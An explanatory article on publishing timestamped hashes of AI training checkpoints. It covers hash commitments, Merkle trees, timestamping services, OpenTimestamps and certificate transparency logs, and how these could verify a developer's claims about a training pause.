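# Timestamped public logs of AI checkpoint hashes

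## What is a public log of checkpoint hashes, and what question does it answer?

A public log of checkpoint hashes is a dated list of short cryptographic fingerprints that an AI developer publishes while it trains a model. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and during that time the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, partly so that it can resume training after a crash. It publishes each checkpoint's fingerprint, called a hash, in the log but keeps the checkpoint itself private. Once an entry is in the log, nobody, including the developer, can change or remove it without others noticing. When the developer later makes a claim about what it trained and when, outsiders can compare the claim with the log.

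Such a log answers only the narrow question of whether an exact file existed by a given date. Interest in it comes mostly from a broader worry about whether a developer that promised to stop training really stopped. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for coordination that would let advanced labs verify that their rivals had stopped or slowed down, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The company also wanted assurance that nobody could use a joint slowdown as cover for getting ahead. A log of hashes is a cheap way to do part of this checking.

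### A pause on 1 March

Suppose a developer promises to pause all training from 1 March. In June it releases a model clearly stronger than any it had shown before, and says it finished the model in February and spent the spring testing it. That may well be true, since careful testing takes time.

Without a log, outsiders have little evidence of when a model was trained. They can ask for the training record, but every date in it comes from the developer's own machines, and anyone who controls a computer can set the date on a file. Employees might confirm the developer's account, and electricity bills might be consistent with it, but none of this ties a date to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

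With a log, the developer can point to an entry from, say, 20 February and give the released file to a checker whom both sides trust. The checker computes the file's hash. If it matches the February entry, the file existed on 20 February, before the pause. If no entry up to 1 March matches, the developer cannot use the log to show that its model predates the pause.

A missing entry doesn't prove that a model was finished after 1 March, because the developer may have finished it in February and neglected to log the file. The parties can settle this by agreeing beforehand that a model with no entry by 1 March counts as a model from after 1 March. An honest developer then has good reason to log in February and no grounds for complaint in June. Without that rule, a developer can skip logging whenever it is inconvenient, without consequence.

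The match also has to be exact. If the developer finished the main training in February and then briefly trained the model again in April to refuse dangerous requests, the released file has a new hash. Converting the weights to a more compact number format also changes the hash. The log can still date the February file, but the developer has to account for the work done between that file and the released one. Whether that work breaks the pause depends on what the parties agreed to.

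### Hashes, commitments and openings

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) defines a checkpoint as the number of training steps completed, the weights at that point, and anything else needed to resume training, such as the state of the random-number generator. For a toy model with three weights, the file might contain "step 1,000; 0.12, −0.40, 0.93". Many training methods also keep running averages for each weight, called the optimizer state, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that the checkpoint should then include them. A real checkpoint can take up terabytes.

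A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a terabyte of weights or a single word. Even the smallest change to the file produces a very different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown file from its SHA-256 hash, or to find two different files with the same hash.

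These two difficulties make a published hash a commitment. It is *binding* because the developer cannot later produce a different file with the same hash, and *hiding* because readers have no practical way to recover the file from the hash. The developer *opens* the commitment by later showing the file, so that someone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

AI developers already use commitments of this sort for other purposes. By April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that the company could not describe publicly until the software's maintainers had fixed them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore published fifteen hashes of flaw reports and working attacks. They promised to publish the document behind each hash when the disclosure process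 ended, at most 135 days after the company had reported the flaw. They concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Similarly, a checkpoint hash from 20 February may belong to a highly capable model, random numbers or unrelated data, and outsiders cannot tell which until the developer reveals the file.

A hash can fail to hide a file that is easy to guess. Suppose the developer commits to a one-line settings file that gives the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the weights. There are perhaps a few hundred plausible values, so a rival can hash them all and see which one matches. The usual remedy is a salt, a long random string that the developer adds to the file before hashing, keeps secret, and reveals with the file at the opening. Nobody can guess billions of weights, so a secret model's checkpoint hardly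 needs a salt unless someone else, such as a thief or a partner company, may have a copy. Without a salt, they could hash their copy, find the matching entry and learn when the developer logged the file.

An opening need not be public either. Shavit proposes an isolated computer cluster that both the developer and the verifier (the auditor, regulator or foreign state that checks the claim) trust. The developer loads its files onto the cluster, which hashes them, compares the results with the hashes on record, and reveals only the verdict.

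These logs depend on hash functions staying unbroken. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising readers to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Those are methods for digital signatures and for exchanging keys, and SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) and SHA-3 use neither. Anthropic and OpenAI also report that the findings do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards of NIST, the US standards body, and one of those standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions. The hashes are therefore probably safe, but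 the signatures that log operators put on their lists need replacing.

### From single files to whole training runs

A long training run may produce thousands of checkpoints, and a developer can cover them all with one published hash by arranging them in a Merkle tree. With four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together, does the same for C and D, and finally hashes those two results together. This last hash, called the root, is the only one the developer has to publish. To show later that C was in the tree, the developer hands over C, the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one, without seeing A or B. Doubling the number of checkpoints adds only one hash to this proof, so a tree with a million checkpoints needs about twenty.

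The tree can hold more than weights. Shavit defines a training transcript as the settings of the run (including code and random seed), the training data in the order they were used, and the checkpoints saved during the run. A small transcript might consist of "seed 17, learning rate 0.0003", a list of 50,000 batches of text, and a checkpoint for every thousandth batch.

With a transcript, a verifier can load the twelfth checkpoint, feed in the next thousand batches, and check whether training arrives at the thirteenth, which it could not do with the weights alone. The stretch of training between two such checkpoints is called a segment, and running it again is called re-execution. Repeating an entire run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware differences would make the two runs diverge anyway, so verifiers re-execute a sample of segments and accept a near match.

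### Four kinds of false record

A developer's training record can be false because the developer backdated it, edited it afterwards, invented it, or left something out. A log protects very well against some of these and hardly at all against others.

A developer backdates a model if, for example, it finishes the model in April but claims to have finished it in February. A log exposes this because the developer would have needed the file's hash for a February entry, two months before the file existed.

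An edited record was accurate when it was first made. Suppose a developer lists its training data in February, learns in May that the agreement forbids some of the sources, and deletes them from the list. A log exposes the edit when the developer opens the commitment, if the developer committed in February to the data list as well as the weights.

A developer can log, on time, an invented record of training that never took place. The log commits the developer to that record before anyone checks it, but someone still has to test whether it is true. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a ledger that links training data to model weights, states that the ledger makes tampering evident but is not meant to prove that each training step was correct. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) faked runs by training only part of the way and filling in the rest with slightly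 altered copies of genuine training statistics. Three statistical detectors did little better than chance at telling the fakes from honest runs. Re-executing ten random segments caught every run that was half fake, but missed between 31 and 49 percent of the runs that were one-tenth fake. Their models were tiny, with at most 500,000 weights, and they had not built the ledger itself, so the result is evidence about re-execution more than about logging.

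A record is incomplete if it leaves out a run or a model, and nobody can detect the omission from the log alone. In the March example, the developer could keep training in another data centre without logging or releasing anything, and nobody else would find an unlogged file to ask about. This is the most serious gap for anyone who wants to verify a pause.

Even a true and complete record would not show whether the model is good or safe to use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the overlap between the two fields, points out that published hashes of model weights let users confirm that they have the authentic model, but that a model's identity does not establish that it deserves trust.

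### Where the idea came from

Berghoff, at Germany's federal office for information security, was worried about poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into the training data. In a 2020 paper, Berghoff proposed that developers put the network design, the training method, a hash of every training item, the order in which the items were used and the checkpoints into one hash tree and sign its root. A verifier could then repeat the whole training run or, with less computation, a random sample of its segments.

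Berghoff calculated how likely a verifier is to miss false segments when checking only a random sample. If a run has *m* segments, *a* of them false, and the verifier checks *v* at random, the probability of missing every false segment is about (1 − *a*/*m*)^*v*. With 2,500 segments, five of them false and fifty checked, that probability is about 90 percent. Berghoff also identified a worse attack, in which the developer reports an ordinary number of steps for one segment but actually runs many more, using a large amount of poisoned data. Only re-executing that segment would be sure to reveal it.

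The scheme has no public log and no independent record of when the root was signed. A signature shows who vouches for the root, but a developer that holds its own signing key can build and sign a new tree in June. The signed tree therefore would not settle the 1 March dispute unless an outsider had received the root in February.

Shavit came to the subject from arms control. In a 2023 paper, he considers how governments could verify rules on large training runs when a developer will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. His design builds on Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method by Hengrui Jia and colleagues for proving who trained a model, but assumes a stronger opponent that knows the true transcript and may spend more than the original cost of training to forge another. AI chips occasionally save hashes of the weights in their memory, at random times so that the developer cannot swap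 in fake weights just beforehand. The verifier inspects a sample of the chips, and needs a larger sample to catch smaller runs. The developer must also supply a hashed transcript that accounts for each saved hash, and must commit to it before knowing which tests the verifier will run. Shavit compares this to nuclear inspectors' practice of not disclosing all their methods.

Most of that system needs new firmware, inspectors and a register of chips. But Shavit lists logging and publishing hashed transcripts of large training runs among the steps that companies could take immediately. The aim was to show that the approach is feasible and to start work towards an industry standard. Shavit adds that publication would not prove that the companies "*hadn't also* trained undisclosed models". The full design relies on chip records and inspections to catch those hidden runs, and a public log on its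 own includes neither.

Later work has mostly developed parts of this idea. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a way for the developer to commit to a run's random seed in advance, which leaves a forger one less thing to adjust afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists on-chip weight logging, which it credits to Shavit, as one option and pairs it with tests of whether a transcript leads to the logged weights. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer post one Merkle root for each pass through the training data. The trainer keeps only the segments that the verifier draws for checking and deletes the rest, which in their tests cut checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

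## How can a timestamp prove when a file existed?

Berghoff's signed hash tree could not settle a dispute about dates, so someone other than the developer has to supply the date. The simplest arrangement is a trusted clerk. On 20 February the developer gives the clerk the hash of its checkpoint, and the clerk writes it in a ledger with the date. In June the verifier asks to see the ledger.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, asked how clients could avoid having to trust a clerk of this kind. One of their main examples was an inventor who needs to show who had an idea first. Inventors traditionally kept daily notes in a sewn notebook with numbered pages, where tampering would leave visible traces. Altering a digital file leaves no such traces.

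The client sends the clerk only a hash, so the clerk never sees the document and doesn't have to store it. The clerk adds the date, signs the result and sends it back, so the client can immediately check that the hash and date are correct. But if the developer bribes the clerk in June, the clerk can sign a certificate dated 20 February, and the signature will be valid.

### Linking each timestamp to the last

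Haber and Stornetta's solution relies on the fact that nobody knows in advance who will ask for a timestamp or which hashes they will send. The clerk numbers its certificates and copies details of each one into the next. In their notation, certificate number *n* is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), with Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)).

Here t is the time, id is the client, y is the hash the client sent, and L is the link to the previous certificate. H is a hash function, so each link contains a fingerprint of the link before it and, through that link, of the whole history. The clerk also tells each client who came next.

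Suppose the developer's request on 20 February is number 812, and a law firm makes request 813. The law firm's certificate then contains the developer's hash. If a verifier in June doubts the date, it can call the law firm and ask to see certificate 813, then call client 814, and so on for as long as it likes.

Suppose the clerk wants to help the developer pass off an April file as a February one. Certificate 813, which follows the forged one, would have to contain the April file's hash, but the law firm has held that certificate since February with a different hash in it. The clerk would need to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible. The clerk also can't issue a certificate for a future date, because it would need details of requests that nobody has made yet.

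The clerk can still cheat by inventing a chain of certificates for clients it controls, long enough that even the most suspicious verifier would give up checking. Just, in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures*, also demonstrated a collusion attack on the scheme. The scheme is vulnerable because the verifier learns whom to contact from the certificates themselves, so it needs a copy of the chain, or at least some of its hashes, from another source.

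Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no clerk. The client's hash seeds a random-number generator, which picks *k* other clients, and each of them signs the hash and the current time. A cheating developer can't choose the signers, so it would have to keep altering its file until the generator happened to pick only accomplices. If half of all clients are corrupt and *k* is 100, this takes about 2^100 (10^30) attempts. The drawback is that the chosen clients must be available to sign at short notice.

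### A signed token from a timestamping authority

Many commercial services still rely on a trusted third party, called a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), which engineers usually call RFC 3161, sets out the format of timestamp requests and responses.

The developer sends the authority the checkpoint's hash, the name of the hash function and usually a nonce, a random number used once. The authority reads its clock and returns a signed token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the nonce. The developer checks the signature, checks the nonce to make sure the reply isn't a copy of an old one, and stores the token with the checkpoint. In June the verifier recomputes the checkpoint's hash, compares it with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

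Using a timestamping authority is the most precise of the common designs. The authority's signed token gives the time to the second or better, and the authority can state its clock's margin of error. But the verifier has to trust the authority to be honest, keep its clock accurate and guard its signing key.

If the key leaks, the thief can sign tokens for any date, including dates before the theft. The standard therefore requires the key's certificate to be revoked, and after that nobody can rely on any token signed with the key, even a genuine one. An authority that kept a full record of its tokens may be able to identify the genuine ones. The developer can also protect itself by getting tokens from two or three authorities, ideally in different countries, since a forger would then need all of their keys.

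### Linked timestamps with published roots

A hash calendar, such as the one run by the Estonian company Guardtime, also uses linking. Every second, the service builds a Merkle tree from the hashes it has just received. The root of that tree becomes one leaf of a much larger tree, the calendar, which has a leaf for every second since the start of 1970. At regular intervals, the operator publishes the calendar's current root somewhere that many people will keep a copy, such as a newspaper.

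The developer's proof is the path of hashes from its checkpoint up through that second's tree, and then through the calendar to the printed root. The calendar now has about 1.8 billion leaves, so the calendar part of the path takes about 31 steps. Each step records whether the neighbouring hash goes on the left or the right. This sequence of lefts and rights leads to only one calendar leaf, so the verifier can work out the second from the path.

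Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* describes a scheme that depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. In a hash calendar, those values are the printed roots. Once a root has appeared in the newspaper, the verifier needs only a sound hash function and a surviving copy of the newspaper, and no longer has to trust the operator. This also limits the damage from a leaked key. The operator may use a key to sign proofs that no printed root covers yet, and a thief could forge those, but could not use the key to change anything under a root already in print.

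A proof gives a time to the second, but outsiders can be sure only that the file existed before the newspaper went to press. If the operator prints a root on the 15th of each month, the first independent evidence for a checkpoint logged on 20 February is from 15 March, two weeks into the pause. A dishonest operator could have backdated a file created on 10 March, provided that no other clients compared their receipts. Certificate transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, lets outsiders make such comparisons continually. The parties to a pause would therefore want a root printed on the day it begins, whatever the usual schedule.

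### OpenTimestamps

OpenTimestamps, a free service that the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd launched in 2016, uses the Bitcoin ledger in place of a newspaper. The ledger is the digital currency's list of transactions, and thousands of computers around the world keep copies of it.

The developer's software hashes the checkpoint, mixes in a salt, and sends the result to several servers. Each server combines requests from many users in a Merkle tree and, usually within a few hours, puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Once the transaction is in a block (a batch of transactions that the network adds to the ledger), the developer fetches and stores the path from the checkpoint's hash to that block. A verifier can then check the path against any copy of the ledger without contacting the servers.

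Each block contains the hash of the block before it, much like Haber and Stornetta's certificates. Adding a block also takes a lot of computation by design. The network accepts a block only if its hash falls below a very low threshold, so miners, the computers that add blocks, have to try an enormous number of variations to find one that does. To place an April file in a February block, a forger would have to redo this work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network while it kept adding new blocks.

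The verifier has to trust that no forger controls most of Bitcoin's mining power, that SHA-256 is sound, and that its own copy of the ledger is the real one. It doesn't have to trust what the servers report. At worst they can lose or delay a request, so the software uses several of them.

Bitcoin block times are imprecise. Miners set the time on their own blocks, and the rules require only that it be later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks (usually about an hour ago) and no more than two hours ahead of other computers' clocks. The servers add further delay, so a developer with a 1 March deadline should send its hash at least a day early.

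A finished proof contains no signature, so nobody can forge a proof with a leaked key. The servers hold keys to the bitcoins they use to pay for transactions. Someone who stole those keys could spend the bitcoins and stop a server from making new timestamps, but the old timestamps would still be valid.

A developer can combine these designs. Sending the same hash to a hash calendar, OpenTimestamps and two timestamping authorities costs almost nothing compared with a training run. The authorities' tokens give a precise time, and the other two proofs remain valid if the authorities' keys leak.

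### Showing that a file is not older than it seems

All of these designs prove that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was new then. A developer can timestamp a model from last year today, and the timestamp will be accurate. Haber and Stornetta wrote that if any time can pass between creating a document and timestamping it, the timestamp is only "evidence that a document has not been back-dated".

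In the March dispute that is enough, because the developer wants to show that its model is old. But sometimes a verifier needs to know that a file is recent. During a pause, for example, the developer might agree to log whatever is on its computers each week, and the verifier would want to know that the logged files weren't prepared months earlier.

One can show that something is recent by including information that nobody could have had earlier, as in a photograph of a hostage holding today's newspaper. A randomness beacon is a convenient source of such information. NIST runs one that publishes a new 512-bit random number every minute. Another, drand, is run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. It publishes a new value every few seconds, and a large enough share of the group's members must work together to compute each one.

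A beacon value can date the weights only if it affects the training that produces them. If the developer hashes today's value together with last year's weights, the weights are still a year old, even though the bundle is new. Haber and Stornetta made the same point about telephone calls. If a telephone switch can't connect a call without linking information from the previous one, the timestamp is part of the call and limits both how early and how late the call could have taken place.

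During training, the developer can use the beacon value to set the order of the data. Suppose the developer has checkpoint A and is about to train the next segment.

1. At 09:00 on 18 February, it takes the beacon's latest value, hashes it together with A's hash, and uses the result as a random seed.
2. It shuffles the next batches of data with this seed and trains on them in that order. The segment ends at 06:00 on 20 February with checkpoint B.
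3. It hashes B and sends the hash to OpenTimestamps. The root goes into a Bitcoin block with the time 08:00 on 20 February.

The beacon gives the earlier bound and Bitcoin the later one, so the developer produced B within a window of 47 hours, or 49 if the verifier allows two hours for Bitcoin's imprecise clock. The timestamp alone establishes the later bound. To establish the earlier one, the verifier must re-execute the segment from A in the order set by the seed and check that the result is close to B. Without this check, the developer could have trained B a year earlier and attached the seed to its record afterwards.

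Even then, the earlier bound applies only to the exact weights, not to what the model can do. Checkpoint A may be a year old and almost as capable as B, and a developer can turn an old model into a new file by running a few training steps with a fresh seed. Beacons therefore only partly protect against a developer that trains models in advance to log during a pause.

The earlier bound also fails if the developer can learn beacon values ahead of time, through a leak or by colluding with whoever runs the beacon. Hashing together values from two unrelated beacons helps, because the result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the values is.

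### What happens when the cryptography ages

Haber and Stornetta pointed out that if someone breaks a hash function, every timestamp that relied on it comes into question, including those from years before. A bank, by contrast, can replace a broken hash function without invalidating the payments it has already made. Hash functions can be broken quickly. Haber and Stornetta's paper cites MD4, designed by the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, as a practical choice that seemed "reasonably secure", but in 1996 Hans Dobbertin published two different inputs with the same MD4 hash.

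Two different files with the same hash are called a collision. A developer that can find collisions could prepare two different models with the same hash in February, log the hash once, and decide in June which model to show. It couldn't use a collision attack to match a model made in April to a hash it published in February, because the April model would have to produce that exact hash, which is much harder than finding any two files that share one.

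Haber and Stornetta found it somewhat reassuring that a forger needs a collision between meaningful documents. Most collisions would be gibberish, since only one in 2^100 strings of 100 bytes is plain ASCII text, for instance. This requirement does little to protect checkpoints, because the last few digits of billions of weights can take almost any value without noticeably changing the model. A forger can put the bits needed for a collision in those digits.

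SHA-256 itself is still secure. It processes each block of data in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026) gives the history. Collision attacks had reached 24 steps by 2008 and later reached 31, where they stayed for more than a decade. In 2026 researchers produced an actual collision for 36 steps, and theoretical attacks reached 38 and then 39. One attack on 39 steps needs about 2^108.8 computations, far more than anyone can perform, and the full function has 25 more steps. Still, the record has risen by eight steps in a year after a long standstill, so it would be unwise to assume that a log can use SHA-256 forever.

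This work is separate from the discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December. Their joint statement doesn't mention hash functions, so it gives no evidence about whether hash functions are secure. Two days earlier, NIST (2026) assessed recent research results from Anthropic and reported that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Anthropic published in July, one on HAWK, a signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack concerns hash functions.

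The US National Security Agency gave more detail in its own advisory. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the agency's list of algorithms for organisations to look for in their systems. The list includes signature and key exchange methods but no hash functions. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, infers that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", though neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed this.

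If Valsorda is right, old proofs from hash calendars and OpenTimestamps remain valid because they rest on hashes, but authorities that sign with those curves are vulnerable. Drand might be too, because its values are signatures on BLS12-381, which Valsorda includes among the 256-bit curves despite its name. Anyone who could forge those signatures could compute drand's values in advance, so the values would no longer prove anything about when a file was made.

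Timestamps can be renewed before their signature scheme is broken. Suppose a developer has a token from February and expects the authority's signature scheme to fail. It can timestamp the token in a hash calendar or on Bitcoin. A later verifier can then see that the token existed when only the authority could have signed it, and can still trust the February date. The developer doesn't need to access the weights for this. It does need to act in time, and the companies are not publishing exactly when they made their discoveries, so a verifier can't use their statement to work out which old signatures predate them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, and the critical ones sooner.

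When a hash function weakens, the developer has to hash the checkpoint again with a stronger function and timestamp the new hash together with the old token. A new timestamp on the old token alone would protect only the old hash, and a forger who can find collisions could still have two files that match it. For a run with thousands of checkpoints of a terabyte each, rehashing means reading petabytes of data. It also requires the files themselves, so others can't do it for the developer without access, and nobody can do it for a checkpoint the developer has deleted.

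A developer can avoid most of this by logging two hashes of each checkpoint from the start, one from SHA-256 and one from SHA-3, which works on a different principle. To cheat, it would then need two different files that share both hashes, so the entry remains reliable as long as either function is secure. This adds one hash computation per checkpoint, done while the file is already in memory.

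## How does an append-only log reveal tampering by its own operator?

The operator of a hash calendar can still alter its records undetected until the next root goes to print, if its clients don't compare receipts. Certificate transparency removes most of this opportunity by letting outsiders check an operator's records at any time.

A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its built-in list, so one careless or hacked authority can endanger every website. In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. An attacker who had one of these certificates and could intercept traffic could impersonate the website it named, and the website's owner had no reliable way to find out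 that the certificate existed. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), this attack prompted the creation of certificate transparency.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) proposed putting every certificate in public logs. An authority can still issue a bad certificate for example.com, but the domain's owner can find it by searching the logs. A later version of the standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), adds that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, given some rule about what the log accepts. The industry has not adopted version 2.0, but its trees and proofs work the same way as those in the original.

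### A tree of eight entries

Suppose a log contains eight checkpoint hashes. Real logs use SHA-256, but a toy hash function makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The toy function combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results, and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. It would be insecure in practice because anyone could find other numbers that give the same answer, but the tree it produces has the same structure as a real one.

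```
                 82
            /          \
       72                  53
     /    \              /    \
   62      27          68      65
  /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
 12  47  83  26      59  71  38  94
```

The bottom row holds the hashes of the eight entries, called the leaves. Each number above the leaves combines the two below it. For example, 3 × 83 + 7 × 26 is 431, which leaves a remainder of 27. The number at the top, 82, is the root.

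At regular intervals the operator signs a statement, called the signed tree head, that gives the time, the number of entries and the root. Here it might read "20 February, 18:00; 8 entries; root 82".

Suppose the developer's checkpoint is the third entry, with the hash 83. To prove that it is in the log, the operator supplies three other hashes, 26, 62 and 53. This is an inclusion proof. The verifier hashes the checkpoint file itself, gets 83, and works upwards:

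1. 83 and 26 combine to 27.
2. 62 and 27 combine to 72.
3. 72 and 53 combine to 82, which matches the signed root.

If the file's hash were 84, the same steps would end at 44 and the proof would fail. In a real log with a million entries, a proof needs about twenty hashes, which take up about 640 bytes.

Before hashing, real logs also put a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Otherwise someone could pass off the pair 62 and 27 as the content of a single entry with the hash 72.

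### Proving that the log has only grown

To check whether the operator has replaced or removed entries, the verifier needs a tree head that it saved earlier and a consistency proof, which links the old head to the new one. An inclusion proof doesn't show this for entries other than the one it covers.

Suppose the verifier saved a head when the log had only six entries. The root was then 86, the combination of 72 and 68. The log now has eight entries, and its root is 82. The operator supplies 72, 68 and 65 as a consistency proof. The verifier combines 72 and 68 to get the old root, 86. It then combines 68 and 65 to get 53, and 72 and 53 to get the new root, 82. Together, 72 and 68 stand for the first six entries, and both calculations use them, so those entries are the same in both trees. For a million entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

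Suppose the operator wants to help the developer backdate a model from April. It replaces the third entry, 83, with the April file's hash, 31. This changes the hash of the first four entries from 72 to 91 and the root from 82 to 38. A verifier that saved the old head asks for a consistency proof, and the operator can't produce one, because with a real hash function it is infeasible to find hashes that lead to both the old root and the new one. Laurie and colleagues point out that when an audit fails, the auditor generally has signed proof that the log misbehaved.

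An easier way to cheat is to backdate a new entry. Each entry in a certificate log has its own date, and the standard doesn't require entries to be in strict date order. In April the operator could add the April file's hash as the ninth entry and date it 20 February. Every consistency proof would still succeed because the operator only added to the log. But the tree heads from March cover only the first eight entries, which don't include the April file's hash. A verifier should therefore ignore the entry's date and ask for an inclusion proof against a tree head that outsiders saved before 1 March.

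### The delay before an entry appears

In the 2013 design, the operator responds to a submitted certificate with a signed promise to add it to the log within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. This lets authorities issue certificates without waiting for them to be added. The operator may also serve a tree head as old as the delay, so a certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay, normally 48 hours, before anyone can find it in the log.

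For a pause, a checkpoint the developer submits on 28 February may therefore not appear in a tree head until 2 March. The developer should either submit it several days early or agree with the other parties that the operator's promise is enough.

Relying on the promise is risky because it is only a signature, like a timestamping authority's token. In May 2020, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, shut down one of its logs because flaws in its server software might have exposed the signing key (DigiCert, 2020). The company didn't believe anyone had misused the key, but advised certificate authorities to replace any promise they had received from the log after a certain hour the day before. Anyone who stole the key could have backdated promises, but could not have added an entry to tree heads that other people had already saved.

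### Split views

A verifier that first visits the log in June has no saved tree head, so the operator can show it a second version of the log, with 31 as the third entry and 38 as the root. Auditors who have followed the log since February keep seeing the original, with 83 as the third entry and 82 as the root. In this situation, called a split view, both versions only append entries from then on, so everyone's consistency proofs succeed.

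The 2013 standard treats split views, in which a log's operator shows different people different versions of the log, as manageable because people can detect them by comparing roots. According to the later version of the standard, however, an operator can use split views to get around the audits it describes, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until somebody provides a defence.

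The simplest defence is gossip, in which users exchange tree heads. If the newcomer and an older auditor do this, they will find two signed heads for eight entries, one with the root 82 and the other with 38. An honest operator would never sign both. Gossip has been hard to organise for the web because the users are billions of browsers that have no direct contact with each other, and reporting what a browser has received can reveal which sites its owner visits. A checkpoint log would probably have a few dozen serious readers, who could email each other. But gossip usually exposes a split view only after somebody has relied on the false version.

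Witnesses can prevent this. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a witness as an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new head, the witness asks for a proof that it is consistent with the old one, and signs the new head only if the proof is valid. The newcomer in June then accepts a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. An honest witness that has signed the head with 82 will refuse to sign the one with 38.

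The number of signatures a tree head should need depends on how many witnesses might cheat. If there are *M* witnesses and a tree head needs *N* signatures, two conflicting heads can both qualify only if at least 2*N* − *M* witnesses sign both. With fifteen witnesses and a threshold of ten, the operator needs five accomplices. With a threshold of seven, it needs none, because it can show one version to seven honest witnesses and the other to seven more. A higher threshold also makes the log easier to block. With a threshold of ten, the log stops if six witnesses are offline or refuse to sign.

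If each witness also adds the time to its signature, ten signatures on a log head dated 20 February are good evidence that every entry under that head existed by then. The operator can get further evidence by recording the head in a hash calendar or on the Bitcoin blockchain.

Few witnesses exist so far. Transparency.dev describes fifteen small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, that trusted custodians keep running. The hardware and software are open source, so outsiders can inspect them. But according to the article, only TrustFabric, the Google team that developed the devices, has put its reputation behind the network. For a log of AI checkpoints, the fifteen devices would therefore be closer to one witness than fifteen, and that witness would not be independent of AI developers, because Google trains its own models.

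### What happens when the signatures fail

The 2013 standard allows two kinds of signature, RSA and one based on a 256-bit elliptic curve. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect these methods, an outsider might be able to forge a tree head. Two conflicting heads would then no longer prove the operator's guilt, because the operator could blame a forger.

The damage is limited because the tree depends only on hashes. An auditor that downloaded the whole log in February can still show what it contained then, and that evidence is hard to dismiss if twenty auditors have identical copies. Under the later version of the standard, an operator that wants to change its signature method must freeze the log, publish a final tree head and start a new log.

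Post-quantum signatures are large, which is a problem for websites because browsers download several with each certificate. *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a January 2026 draft by O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, partly addresses this by building public logging into the certificate itself. A checkpoint log avoids the problem because one signature on a tree head covers every entry.

### How logs break

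Logs often fail by accident, which sets off the same alarms as the hypothetical tampering described so far. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes a failure that Ayer's own monitoring software found. On 30 June 2021, the software downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log and calculated a root hash that did not match the one in the signed tree head.

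Ayer traced the problem to entry 65,562,066. He calculated its correct hash, flipped each bit in turn, and found that one of the flips produced the hash in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit before DigiCert, the log's operator, signed the tree head. DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because changing the entry to match the wrong hash would have meant breaking SHA-256, and correcting the hash would have produced a second root for a tree size that already had one. DigiCert made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it.

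Ayer counts seven earlier log failures and reports that web users were not affected by any of the eight, because browsers require each certificate to have promises from several logs. More logs have failed since. In March 2025 an overloaded database left entries missing from DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log, and Blevins (2025), writing for the company in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, recommended that browsers retire the log. Chrome retired another DigiCert log that July after "unrecoverable errors" (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). Existing certificates continued to work if they also had a promise from a log in good standing.

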